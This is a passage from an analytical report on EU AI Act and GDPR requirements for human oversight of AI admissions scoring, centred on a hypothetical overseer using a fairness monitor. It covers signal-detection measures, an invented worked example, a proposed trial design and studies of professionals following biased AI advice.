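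The Commission's draft guidelines of July 2026 deal with other questions. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, one set covers which systems count as high-risk and another covers transparency. There is also no official number to compare a monitor's threshold with. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) object in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that the Act warns against unfair bias without naming any measure of fairness.

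The Omnibus also relaxed a general training duty, so organisations that once had to ensure their staff understood AI well enough now only have to take measures to support that understanding. According to the Council of the European Union's summary of the 2025 proposal, training obligations for deployers of high-risk systems would remain. The university therefore shouldn't treat the change as permission to leave Unica untrained.

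### Does the Act require a monitor?

Biewer and colleagues argue that a monitor would be useful, and that the law requires organisations to use technical measures such as theirs if this is the only way to ensure effective human oversight.

The reasoning is valid but limited. Article 14 requires a result, a system that people can effectively oversee, and anyone who must achieve a result must use the means indispensable to it. But a monitor will rarely be indispensable. Unica's system uses only three facts about each applicant, so its provider could replace an opaque model with a simple published formula. Unica could then see for herself how much one place in the ranking changes a score. The provider could also choose a different kind of monitor or decide not to sell the system.

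The argument also assumes that the monitor makes oversight effective, but its designers had not tested this with decision-makers. If the monitor doesn't improve oversight, it cannot be necessary for oversight.

Even if a monitor were the only way, the duty would fall first on the provider. The university must follow the provider's instructions, including any oversight measures the provider leaves to it. If the instructions don't mention a monitor, Article 26 does not clearly oblige the university to buy one.

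Overseeing a system also differs from checking it for unfairness. In *Better together*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) count only five mentions of fairness in the Act and find no definition in its binding articles. They still think that oversight must address discrimination, because Article 14 aims to reduce risks to fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination. This partly supports Biewer and colleagues, but it helps less when an alert concerns arbitrary treatment that discrimination law permits, such as a private lender giving different scores to people from neighbouring towns.

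A supplier would therefore overstate the law if it told customers that the AI Act requires its monitor. It could more reasonably present the monitor as one way for a provider to meet Article 14, if it had evidence that overseers do better with it.

### What the Act leaves to the organisation

Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act turns the hopes people place in human oversight only partly into duties. They identify four gaps, and each affects how much a monitor can achieve:

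- **The provider chooses the oversight measures without knowing the setting.** A supplier that ships one fairness contract to every university may not know who applies to each. Article 72 lets it learn from deployers later, but the Act does not require the two to cooperate before first use.
- **The measures are mostly technical.** Article 14 covers tools such as interfaces but does not mention how an organisation should arrange the work around them. Blame may then fall on the overseer, the person with the least control.
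- **The Act overlooks the side effects of explanations.** People sometimes take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that a system is competent. Unica might be reassured by seeing a counterpart without considering whether the comparison makes sense.
- **Nothing guarantees the overseer enough time.** If Unica has thirty seconds per file, an alert that needs an hour of research into two universities is of little use to her.

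The team proposes mostly organisational remedies. For example, a deployer could ask overseers to form their own view of a case before they see the system's output. The provider's interface may make this impossible by showing the score first, so an evaluator should check the interface as well as the algorithm.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. Laux uses an idea from democratic theory, that institutions earn trust by planning for such failures, to derive six principles for oversight: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. These principles apply mainly to public bodies.

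The principle of justification bears most directly on a monitor. Laux supports researcher Ben Green's proposal that public bodies should have to justify their use of an algorithm in writing and show by experiment that their form of oversight works. In Laux's view, the draft Act contained no duty to run such tests. A university can still adopt the principle voluntarily, and it would then have to test Unica with and without the monitor. Laux also warns that a written justification can create an illusion of certainty where people disagree about what a good outcome is, a warning that applies well to fairness contracts.

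Periodical mandates would mean replacing outside auditors from time to time, so that they don't grow dependent on the companies they check, but new auditors know less about the system. Collective decisions would mean that more than one person judges a case. The Act requires this only for certain systems that identify people from their faces or other bodily features, where at least two people must confirm a match. A university could apply the same rule to alerts such as Alexa's, but the extra review would take up some of the time that the monitor saves.

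### When a decision with a human in it still counts as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

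A university can't safely assume that it avoids Article 22 by having an employee sign each rejection. Laux, writing in 2023, reported the view that a system which recommends students for admission falls outside the article if an employee takes the final decision. The Court of Justice cast doubt on that view in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

SCHUFA calculated how likely a person was to repay a loan and passed the score to a bank, which refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only prepared the decision and that the bank had made it. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people could lose their protection, because the company that produces the score says it decides nothing and the company that uses it cannot explain it. Corrêa and colleagues take the judgment to mean that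 human involvement must be significant and able to change the outcome.

Data protection authorities had already advised that oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and that the person responsible needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The EDPS paper, which does not claim to interpret the law, recommends that organisations treat a system as automated by default when staff rely heavily on its advice. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the rating.

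Unica's instructions look risky by this standard. She must reject everyone below the threshold unless she finds something wrong with the score. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,096 applicants fall below it. Of these, only Alexa has an alert. If Unica trusts the monitor and opens only Alexa's file, the other 999 people receive rejections that no human has considered.

A monitor can therefore make oversight more efficient but also bring more decisions under Article 22. The university would then have to rely on one of the exceptions, or Unica would have to properly consider the cases without alerts too. SCHUFA sold its score to another company, and a court might treat a university that scores its own applicants differently. But the case for applying Article 22 seems at least as strong when the same organisation produces the score and sends the rejection.

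### Why monitoring groups requires sensitive data

Unica's monitor needs only the three facts that the decision system already has. But someone has to know the applicants' ethnic origin to find out whether low scores like Alexa's go mainly to one ethnic group.

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the use of data on racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. It does not cover sex or age, which fall under the GDPR's ordinary rules. A monitor can therefore compare men with women far more easily than it can compare ethnic groups, even though racial and ethnic origin has the widest protection in EU discrimination law.

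Biewer and colleagues describe the ban as preventive, because an organisation that doesn't know a person's ethnic origin cannot deliberately use it against them. The ban doesn't protect against proxies such as the ranking of Alexa's university, and it makes their effects harder to find.

An employer generally can't rely on consent to collect sensitive data from job applicants, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given and applicants may fear that refusing will count against them. University applicants have much the same reason to worry.

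Biewer and colleagues suggest a group analysis of alert records, which would also need such data. The analysts could withhold the data from both the decision system and Unica, so that an applicant's ethnic origin would not influence her, but they would still need a legal basis for using it.

### The permission to look for bias

The AI Act provides a limited legal basis. In its original form, it allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus moved the permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI. It applies already, so that organisations can prepare for the high-risk duties. Use of the data must be exceptional and strictly necessary, and the preamble keeps the original conditions:

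- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the storage period ends.
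- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The ban on access by other parties matters to anyone who buys monitoring as an online service, because the supplier may count as one.

It is less clear whether the permission covers a monitor that checks a system already in use. Article 4a in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* ties the provider's permission to two points of Article 10 that deal with bias in training, validation and testing data, whereas a monitor checks outputs. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, read the proposed version of the Omnibus narrowly in this way and concluded that monitoring after release would have to rely on the GDPR alone.

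The final preamble gives some support to a wider reading. It explains the extension on the ground that deployers' actions can cause bias, and such bias may appear only once a system is in use. But a preamble can only help interpret an article and cannot add a permission the article lacks. Until a court or regulator settles the question, a university should not assume that Article 4a lets it collect applicants' ethnic origin for continuous monitoring.

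### Comparing groups without seeing anyone's answer

He and colleagues propose a way to avoid the problem in hiring. Their team included computer scientists, lawyers and staff of the job platform InfoJobs. They used secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data.

The employer holds the applications without sensitive details, the system's scores and the hiring results. An independent third party, such as a research centre or a charity, asks candidates about characteristics such as ethnic origin. It asks only after they know whether they got the job, and they are free to refuse. The calculation then works as follows:

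1. The third party turns a candidate's answer into a code, say 2 for a certain ethnic group.
2. It picks a random number, say 731, and splits the code into two shares. The employer receives 733, and the third party keeps −731. It then deletes the original answer.
3. If a candidate declines to answer, the third party splits a dummy code in the same way, so the employer can't tell who took part.
4. The two parties run a joint calculation that adds the shares without showing either of them the sum. It checks which group each candidate belongs to, leaves out the dummies and combines the rest with the employer's records.
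5. Both see only results for whole groups, such as the share of each group that the employer hired.

The lawyers on the team asked for the independent third party, the late timing and the free choice because these make it more plausible that consent is voluntary. The industry members wanted no direct access to sensitive data, partly because candidates might distrust a company that collected it. They also asked for measures covering the applicant pool, the system's rankings and the final hires, with minimum numbers of candidates and estimates of reliability. They wanted a dashboard that non-specialists could read and reports that would also serve as proof of compliance.

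InfoJobs tried the method on 1,778,532 applications that 687,638 candidates made between January and June 2024. The calculation took about 46 minutes, fast enough for daily or weekly checks. In a separate test on invented data, the results matched an ordinary calculation almost exactly.

This is good evidence that the computation is practical on a large scale, but not that the whole arrangement works, because InfoJobs acted as the third party itself and used only age and gender. Candidates had already given the platform this information, and Article 9 does not cover it. Nobody has yet shown that enough candidates would tell an outside body their ethnic origin, particularly after a rejection. Those who do may also differ from those who don't, which could distort the comparison.

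The privacy guarantee depends on the employer and the third party never pooling their shares, since anyone with both could add them together to recover the original data. The method also doesn't hide what can be inferred from the results. If only one member of a group applied and the hiring rate for that group is zero, anyone who knows both facts can tell that this person was not hired.

Small groups cause a statistical problem too. He and colleagues suggest reporting a margin of error, which for a rate T among n people is roughly:

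Margin of error (95%) = 1.96 × √[T × (1 − T) ÷ n]

If 40 members of a minority take part and the employer hires 30% of them, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. A gap of 10 percentage points between this group and another could easily be due to chance.

Candidates answer only after the decision, so the method would suit a compliance officer who reviews each admissions round, not Unica. Even for that use, the InfoJobs team struggled to choose thresholds that made sense both legally and for each kind of job, which limited the system's use for automatic alerts.

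## Testing whether the monitor helps overseers catch unfair outputs

A test of whether a monitor makes people better overseers has to compare people who use it with people who don't, because nobody can find this out by inspecting the software.

### What psychology predicts

Biewer and colleagues expect the monitor to improve overseers' situation awareness and to help them develop warranted trust, which means relying on a system as much as its reliability justifies. Both ideas come from research on how people work with automated machines.

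Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots, divided situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. Unica reaches the first level when she reads the alert about Alexa and notices that the score is odd. She reaches the second when she works out that a difference of one place between two universities changed the result. She would reach the third by expecting the system to mark down other applicants from universities like Alexa's.

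The alert covers most of the first level but leaves much of the second to Unica. Biewer and colleagues hope that experienced users will reach the third level and predict unfair outputs themselves. But three alerts in 4,096 applications would give Unica little to learn from.

The argument about trust draws on a model by John Lee and Katrina See, in which people judge automation partly by its performance (how reliably it does its job) and partly by its process (how it works and whether that suits the user's goals). Unica could learn something about the decision system's performance from the number of alerts her monitor raises, unless the fairness contract is too lax, and something about the system's process from the synthetic counterparts.

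Biewer and colleagues expect these benefits but say they need testing, and they planned studies in which people make hiring decisions with and without the monitor. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* warns that people can trust an AI system more just because a human oversees it, even if the overseer improves nothing. A monitor might reassure people in the same way, so a test has to measure what overseers do, not just whether they feel well informed.

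### Sensitivity and response bias

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose measuring this with signal detection theory, a framework for studying decisions that people make on uncertain evidence. They treat the overseer as someone who tries to tell faulty outputs from sound ones. For unfairness, there are four possible results:

| | Overseer reports the output as unfair | Overseer lets it stand |
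|---|---|---|
| **Output is unfair** | Hit | Miss |
| **Output is fair** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate, H, is the share of unfair outputs that the overseer reports. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of fair outputs that she reports. Neither rate is very informative alone, because an overseer can get a perfect hit rate by reporting every output and avoid all false alarms by reporting none.

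The theory assumes that each output gives the overseer an impression of unfairness, which may be weak or strong. Unfair outputs give stronger impressions on average, but the two kinds overlap. She reports an output when her impression passes some cut-off. Two numbers describe her performance:

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

Response bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity (d′) measures how well she tells unfair outputs from fair ones, and is 0 if she can't tell them apart. Response bias (c) measures how much evidence she wants before she reports something. It is positive if she is cautious about reporting and negative if she reports readily.

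Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows why the percentage of correct answers can mislead. In an invented memory test, one person recognises 84% of the faces they saw before and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones. Another recognises 98% but wrongly claims to recognise 50% of the new ones. The first gets 84% of the answers right and the second 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2, which means they can tell old faces from new ones equally well. The second person scores lower because they say "yes" more often.

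The problem is worse when unfair outputs are rare. If 1% of outputs are unfair, an overseer who approves everything without looking is right 99% of the time.

Problems with sensitivity and response bias also need different remedies. A monitor that raises Unica's sensitivity gives her useful information, whereas one that changes only her response bias makes her more suspicious or more relaxed, which a university could also do with written instructions. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, note that decades of research on human operators have found decision aids that change response bias without changing sensitivity.

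### Why unfairness is harder to score than inaccuracy

To count hits and false alarms, researchers need to know which outputs are unfair. They can check a prediction against what happened, as Baumeister and colleagues did with COMPAS after two years, but no later event shows whether a score was fair. Langer, Baum and Schlicker therefore argue that anyone measuring the detection of unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness.

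That choice can change the result. Suppose an overseer reports 20 of 100 outputs. By one standard, 20 outputs are unfair, and she reported 15 of them and 5 fair ones, so her d′ is about 2.2. A second standard also counts a score as unfair if the system ignored the fact that an applicant took the test in a second language. By this standard, 30 outputs are unfair, and she reported 16 of them and 4 fair ones, so her d′ for the same reports falls to about 1.7.

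The test needs a standard other than the fairness contract, because using the contract would make the test circular. Every alert from Unica's monitor reflects a real breach of the contract, so by that standard the monitor could never raise a false alarm, and an overseer who obeyed every alert would appear to perform excellently.

Some unfairness is visible only across many outputs. If a system accepts too few women overall, each rejection may look reasonable on its own. To score how well overseers detect such patterns, researchers can treat a whole batch of decisions as one item and ask the overseer whether it shows a problem. This makes the study much larger, because it requires many batches, some with a pattern and some without.

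Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, ask whether a fairness monitor has succeeded if it finds only one type of unfairness. It can succeed at that narrower task, but a report on the test should name the type. For example, a trial could support the claim that overseers caught more cases in which similar applicants received different scores, but it is a much stronger claim that overseers made admissions fairer.

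### An invented example with 4,096 outputs

The following numbers are invented to show how the measures work. Suppose a decision system scores 4,096 applicants, and 40 of the scores are unfair by an independent standard. The monitor flags 30 of the 40. It also flags 2% of the 4,056 fair scores, or about 81. Unica therefore receives 111 alerts, 27% of which correctly identify unfair scores.

She checks every alert and nothing else. She upholds 80% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones, and changes the score whenever she upholds an alert. She therefore corrects 24 unfair scores and wrongly overrides 8 fair ones. Sixteen unfair scores remain, 10 that the monitor never flagged and 6 whose alerts she dismissed.

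| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, on all outputs | 75% | 2% | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Unica, on the alerts | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Both together, on all outputs | 60% | 0.2% | 3.1 | 1.3 |

In the second row, upholding a true alert counts as a hit and upholding a false one counts as a false alarm. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) scores people's use of AI advice in much the same way, but includes only cases where the person's initial decision differed from the advice. This restriction is sensible because accepting advice that matches your own view reveals little about how you use advice.

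Unica and the monitor together distinguish fair from unfair scores better than either does in its own row, but they correct fewer unfair scores than the monitor flagged. If the university had automatically changed every flagged score, it would have corrected 30 unfair scores and wrongly changed 81 fair ones. Unica's checking prevents 73 of those mistakes but loses 6 of the corrections. Gaube and colleagues describe "synergy", in which people and AI together perform better than either alone, as the most demanding form of effective oversight. Whether this example qualifies depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. It also depends on how well Unica would have done without the monitor, which these numbers don't measure.

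### What a lower alert threshold does

The university could make the monitor more sensitive to small differences, for example by tightening the fairness contract. If the monitor is no better at telling fair from unfair, so that its d′ stays at 2.7, it will catch more unfair scores only by flagging more fair ones too. The table assumes that Unica keeps upholding 80% of true alerts and 10% of false ones:

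| Alert threshold | True alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are true | Unfair scores corrected | Fair scores overridden | Unfair scores left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 13 | 61% | 16 | 1 | 24 |
| Original | 30 | 81 | 27% | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Low | 36 | 300 | 11% | 29 | 30 | 11 |

Lowering the threshold corrects five more unfair scores, but Unica has to check 225 more alerts, and 22 more applicants have a fair score changed.

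The best setting depends on how common unfair scores are and how much each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies signal detection to people who check AI-assisted work, also ties the best threshold to the value of right answers and the cost of wrong ones. If the costs already include the value lost by not answering correctly, the rule is:

Best threshold = (fair outputs ÷ unfair outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

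The threshold is how many times more likely the evidence must be for an unfair output than for a fair one before the monitor raises an alert. With 4,056 fair scores and 40 unfair ones, the best threshold is about 101 if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. The original setting has a threshold of about 6.6, which is best only if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The low setting is best if a miss is about 80 times as bad.

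Those ratios may be reasonable, since a false alarm usually takes some of Unica's time, while a miss may deprive an applicant of a place. But the university should choose the ratio openly, because otherwise whoever sets the threshold chooses it without saying so.

### Automation bias and false reassurance

The table assumes that Unica handles every alert equally well, however many there are. People may be less consistent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. This bias can lead people to act on wrong advice or overlook a problem that the system fails to flag.

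Unica could make both mistakes. She might override a fair score because the monitor flagged it, without asking whether the counterpart is plausible, or approve an unfair score because the monitor didn't flag it. But not every such mistake is automation bias. If she would have missed the ten unflagged scores without the monitor too, its failure to flag them did no harm. Only a comparison with unaided overseers can show whether it did harm.

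A study can easily miss the second mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured automation bias by counting how often people abandoned their first answer to follow wrong AI advice, and it acknowledges that this captures only one form of the bias. A trial that copied this method would measure Unica's response to alerts but not to the thousands of scores that come without one.

False reassurance is the more worrying danger for a monitor, because the absence of an alert is evidence of fairness, but weaker evidence than it seems. In the invented example, about 1 in 102 scores is unfair overall, compared with about 1 in 400 of the 3,985 scores without an alert. Unica would be right to worry less about the scores without an alert, but should not treat them as cleared.

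People can trust automation too little as well as too much. *Believing or doubting*, from the French data protection authority (CNIL), reports that research has found no uniform reaction to automation. A long run of false alarms could lead an overseer to distrust the monitor, and she might then dismiss alerts she should uphold.

### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly, less carefully or not at all after many false alarms. A familiar example is hospital staff who hear monitors beep all day. Ignoring an alarm that is nearly always wrong can be reasonable when time is limited, so training people to be more diligent may not solve the problem.

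False alarms are hard to avoid when unfair scores are rare. If only 4 of the 4,096 scores were unfair, a monitor with the same hit and false-alarm rates would raise 3 true alerts and 82 false ones. So if a university improved its decision system and unfair scores became rarer, each alert would be less likely to be correct.

Alarm fatigue could also cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. Suppose that Unica, faced with 336 alerts instead of 111, becomes more sceptical and upholds only 60% of true alerts and 3% of false ones. Her d′ is still 2.1, so she distinguishes true alerts from false ones as well as before. But she now corrects 22 unfair scores, two fewer than with the original setting, while checking three times as many alerts. To correct at least 24, she would have to uphold at least two-thirds of the true alerts.

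It is uncertain whether false alarms damage reliance more than misses do. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* found no evidence that the type of error affected people's willingness to follow an AI, but its participants were not experts and may not have weighed the two errors as professionals would. A trial should therefore test both types of error.

### Designing the trial

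The participants should be people who do this work, such as admissions or recruitment staff, and the researchers should assign them to groups at random. Four groups would separate the main effects:

| Group | What participants receive | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | Files and scores | How much unfairness people find by themselves |
| Working monitor | Files, scores and normal alerts | Whether alerts improve on that |
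| Monitor with a hidden gap | The same, but the monitor never flags one kind of unfairness it should catch | Whether people stop looking when no alert appears |
| Monitor with extra false alarms | The same, plus alerts about many fair scores | Whether people learn to dismiss alerts, including true ones |

The two faulty monitors matter because software fails in use, and people may not notice. The experiment in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* suggests that physicians may struggle to detect AI malfunctions. If overseers trust a faulty monitor as much as a working one, their trust is not warranted.

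Warranted trust in the decision system needs a separate check. Each participant could review one batch from a system with few unfair scores and another from a system with many. If the monitor works as Biewer and colleagues expect, people who use it should rely less on the worse system, and the gap in their reliance between the two systems should be larger than it is for people without a monitor.

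Researchers can establish which scores are unfair by planting the faults themselves. They might start with a simple scoring rule that independent reviewers accept as fair, then add a penalty for certain universities. Every score that the penalty changes is unfair by design. The applicants should be invented, so that the faults harm no real person. Some faults should be ones the monitor can't detect, to show whether it distracts overseers from problems they would otherwise notice. The files should also include fair scores that look surprising because, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* points out, a test that counts only the unfair scores that overseers catch rewards them for being suspicious. Where reviewers disagree about a score, the researchers should report it separately instead of classifying it as fair or unfair.

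**The share of unfair outputs.** The main trial should use a realistic share of unfair scores, because people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. A trial in which half the scores are unfair would produce plenty of hits and misses quickly, but the results would be misleading. With a realistic share of 1%, an overseer who reviews 400 files sees only four unfair scores. If she catches all four, her hit rate is 100% and d′ can't be calculated, because z of 100% is infinite. Wixted describes a standard correction that replaces a perfect rate with 1 − 0.5 ÷ N, where N is the number of cases. Here it gives 87.5%, which is a rough guess from four cases. The main trial should therefore compare whole groups, and a shorter session with more unfair scores could measure individual sensitivity.

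The study needs enough overseers to distinguish the monitor's effect from chance. Suppose each group has 50 overseers who each see four unfair scores, which gives each group 200 chances to catch one. If overseers with the monitor correct 60% of these scores and those without it correct 45%, the gain is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. With only 20 overseers per group, the margin would be about 15 points, and the same gain could easily be due to chance. The true margins are wider because one person's judgements are not independent of one another.

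Both groups should have the same total time, including the time they spend on alerts. If Unica spends 15 minutes on each alert, the alerts take her about 28 hours at the original setting and about 84 at the low threshold. Looking at all 4,096 files for a minute each would take about 68 hours. A monitor that performs well when participants have unlimited time may therefore perform worse than quick reading when their time is limited. The sessions should also last long enough for boredom and alarm fatigue to appear, and include the interruptions and other duties that the job normally involves.

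**Detection and intervention.** An overseer who recognises an unfair score has not yet helped anyone. Sterz and colleagues treat knowing about a risk and having the power to change it as separate conditions, and Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, list both the detection of faulty outputs and the overriding of them as measures of effectiveness. A trial should record them in sequence:

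1. Did the participant report the score as unfair?
2. Did she identify the actual fault, such as the penalty for certain universities?
3. Did she change the score or decide the case by hand?
4. Was the new decision right by the standard the researchers had chosen?

The second step is based on Chen and colleagues, who count a "right-reason hit" when an overseer names the requirement that an output violates. It also tests Endsley's second level, since a participant may report a score only because an alert prompted her to. To test the third level, researchers could pause the session and ask which applicants the system is likely to treat unfairly next. If many participants succeed at the first two steps but fail at the third step, the organisation should examine their authority or instructions before it blames the monitor.

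Before the trial starts, the researchers should publish their standard of fairness, their main measures and the smallest improvement that would justify using the monitor. The main measures should be the share of unfair scores that participants correct and the share of fair scores they wrongly override. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, an organisation could defend any form of oversight afterwards as the best possible. Similarly, if a trial has a dozen measures and no plan, one of them will probably improve by chance.

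### Results that would count against the monitor

The monitor would fail most clearly if, in a large trial, people who had it corrected no more unfair scores than people who didn't, given the same amount of time. A small trial with the same result would be inconclusive. The result counts as evidence against the monitor only if it rules out the improvement that the researchers said in advance would be worthwhile.

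A monitor can also raise the hit rate without helping people tell unfair scores from fair ones. Suppose people without the monitor report 40% of unfair scores and 5% of fair ones, while people with it report 60% and 13%. Sensitivity is about 1.4 in both groups, so the monitor has only made people more willing to report scores. With 4,056 fair scores, mistaken reports would rise from about 200 to about 530. A university might accept this increase if missing unfair scores did enough harm, but it could get the same effect by telling staff to report scores more readily.

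The monitor would also do harm if its users missed more of the unfair scores it failed to flag than the group without a monitor did. This could happen even if they corrected more unfair scores in total, and the applicants harmed might be those whose mistreatment the monitor is least able to detect. Trial reports should therefore give separate results for each kind of planted fault, because an average could hide this harm.

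If overseers rely on the faulty monitors as much as on the working one, the claim about warranted trust fails, but the working monitor may still help people find unfair scores. An organisation could then use it only if somebody else checked that it kept working.

A good result applies to the monitor, fairness contract, decision system and kind of staff in the trial. Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often organisations should repeat such tests, but mention software updates and staff changes as possible occasions. A new fairness contract should also prompt a repeat, because it changes how many alerts people see and how many of them are true.

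## What studies show about people overseeing biased systems

Researchers have often studied what happens when a person has the final say over a biased system but no fairness monitor to help them. The results suggest how much a monitor could help.

In 2019, the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to estimate the risk posed by criminal defendants, with or without an algorithm's score. The scores made the estimates more accurate. But participants could not reliably judge how accurate the algorithm was, and seeing its scores tended to raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones. Testing the algorithm alone would not have revealed this disparity, because it also depended on how people used the scores. Later studies involving professionals and real recruitment have produced conflicting evidence about whether human involvement makes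 a biased system's results fairer.

### Fair and discriminatory advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier completed two tasks. In one, which represented performance at work, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, which represented borrowing, they received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The team used the results to train systems to predict who would do well. The "generic" systems used age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans.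 The "fair" systems left out gender and nationality.

Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Of the professionals, 460 got no advice, 474 got advice from a fair system and 477 from a generic one. The team told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. The screen also displayed the bias and could show two plus signs beside "male" and two minus signs beside "female".

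The professionals followed fair and discriminatory advice equally often, and they rated the two kinds of system as equally fair. But they didn't follow either kind very often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. This cost them money, since bankers with the generic system chose applicants who repaid about 110 units on average, while the applicants it recommended repaid about 120. A conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject advice from software, rather than automation bias.

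The low rate makes the main finding harder to interpret, because people who largely ignore advice have little opportunity to follow one kind more than another. The two kinds of system also shared four of their inputs, so they probably often recommended the same applicant. The fairness ratings are more informative, because the professionals were free to give a lower rating to a system that openly marked women down.

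The advice affected people's choices even though they followed it so loosely. Without advice, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The preference for women disappeared when they used the fair system, and they chose fewer Italians when they used the generic one. The generic system's effect on women is less clear. The conference paper and the summary of the 2025 report say that it led to discrimination against women, but the report's detailed results say that it reduced the existing bias against men, and describe a bias against women only among male professionals. The effect on Italians is therefore the firmer evidence that human review did not stop the system's discrimination.

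The fair system did not remove people's own biases either. Before making any choices, the professionals had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they received fair advice, biased advice or no advice. German professionals remained biased against Italians when they used the fair system. A university could therefore correct its scoring and still make biased decisions, and Unica's monitor would not detect them.

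### Company interests and personal views of fairness

After the experiment, 13 of the professionals volunteered to be interviewed, and seven of them also took part in group workshops. The interviewees distinguished their own biases from those of their employers and of society. They saw themselves as representing their employer, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. One asked whose perspective they were supposed to take, and remarked that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy.

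Interviews with thirteen volunteers can't show how common this attitude is, but they suggest a problem that better detection would not solve. These professionals may have lacked what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, rather than knowledge. If Unica believed that the university mainly wanted to finish admissions quickly, she could understand an alert and still let the score stand.

The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions were right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which announced the results, supports such guidance and recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A monitor like Unica's shows her a difference between two scores, but gives her no guidance on when to override a recommendation and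 no feedback on whether she was right to act on that difference.

### Screening résumés with biased recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that people closely followed biased advice when screening résumés. They analyzed 1,526 rounds of screening for 16 occupations by 528 adults in the United States, recruited online.

In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with similar qualifications. Names and memberships of student and cultural associations indicated each candidate's race. The fifth candidate lacked the right qualifications, and the researchers excluded any round in which a participant chose him. In the remaining rounds, participants therefore had to choose two candidates of one race and one of the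 other.

Participants first worked without advice. They then completed three more rounds in random order, with balanced, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. To set a realistic level of moderate bias, the researchers measured how strongly three language models preferred white candidates when ranking résumés. The severely biased system recommended both qualified candidates of one race and neither of the other. For high-status jobs, such as sales engineer or nurse practitioner, the results were:

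| Recommendations | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Estimated chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

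With severe bias, about 90% of choices favoured the same race as the recommendations. For low-status jobs, such as housekeeper or usher, the figure was about 85%. These percentages measure how often most of a participant's three choices were of the race the recommendations favoured, not how many individual recommendations the participant accepted.

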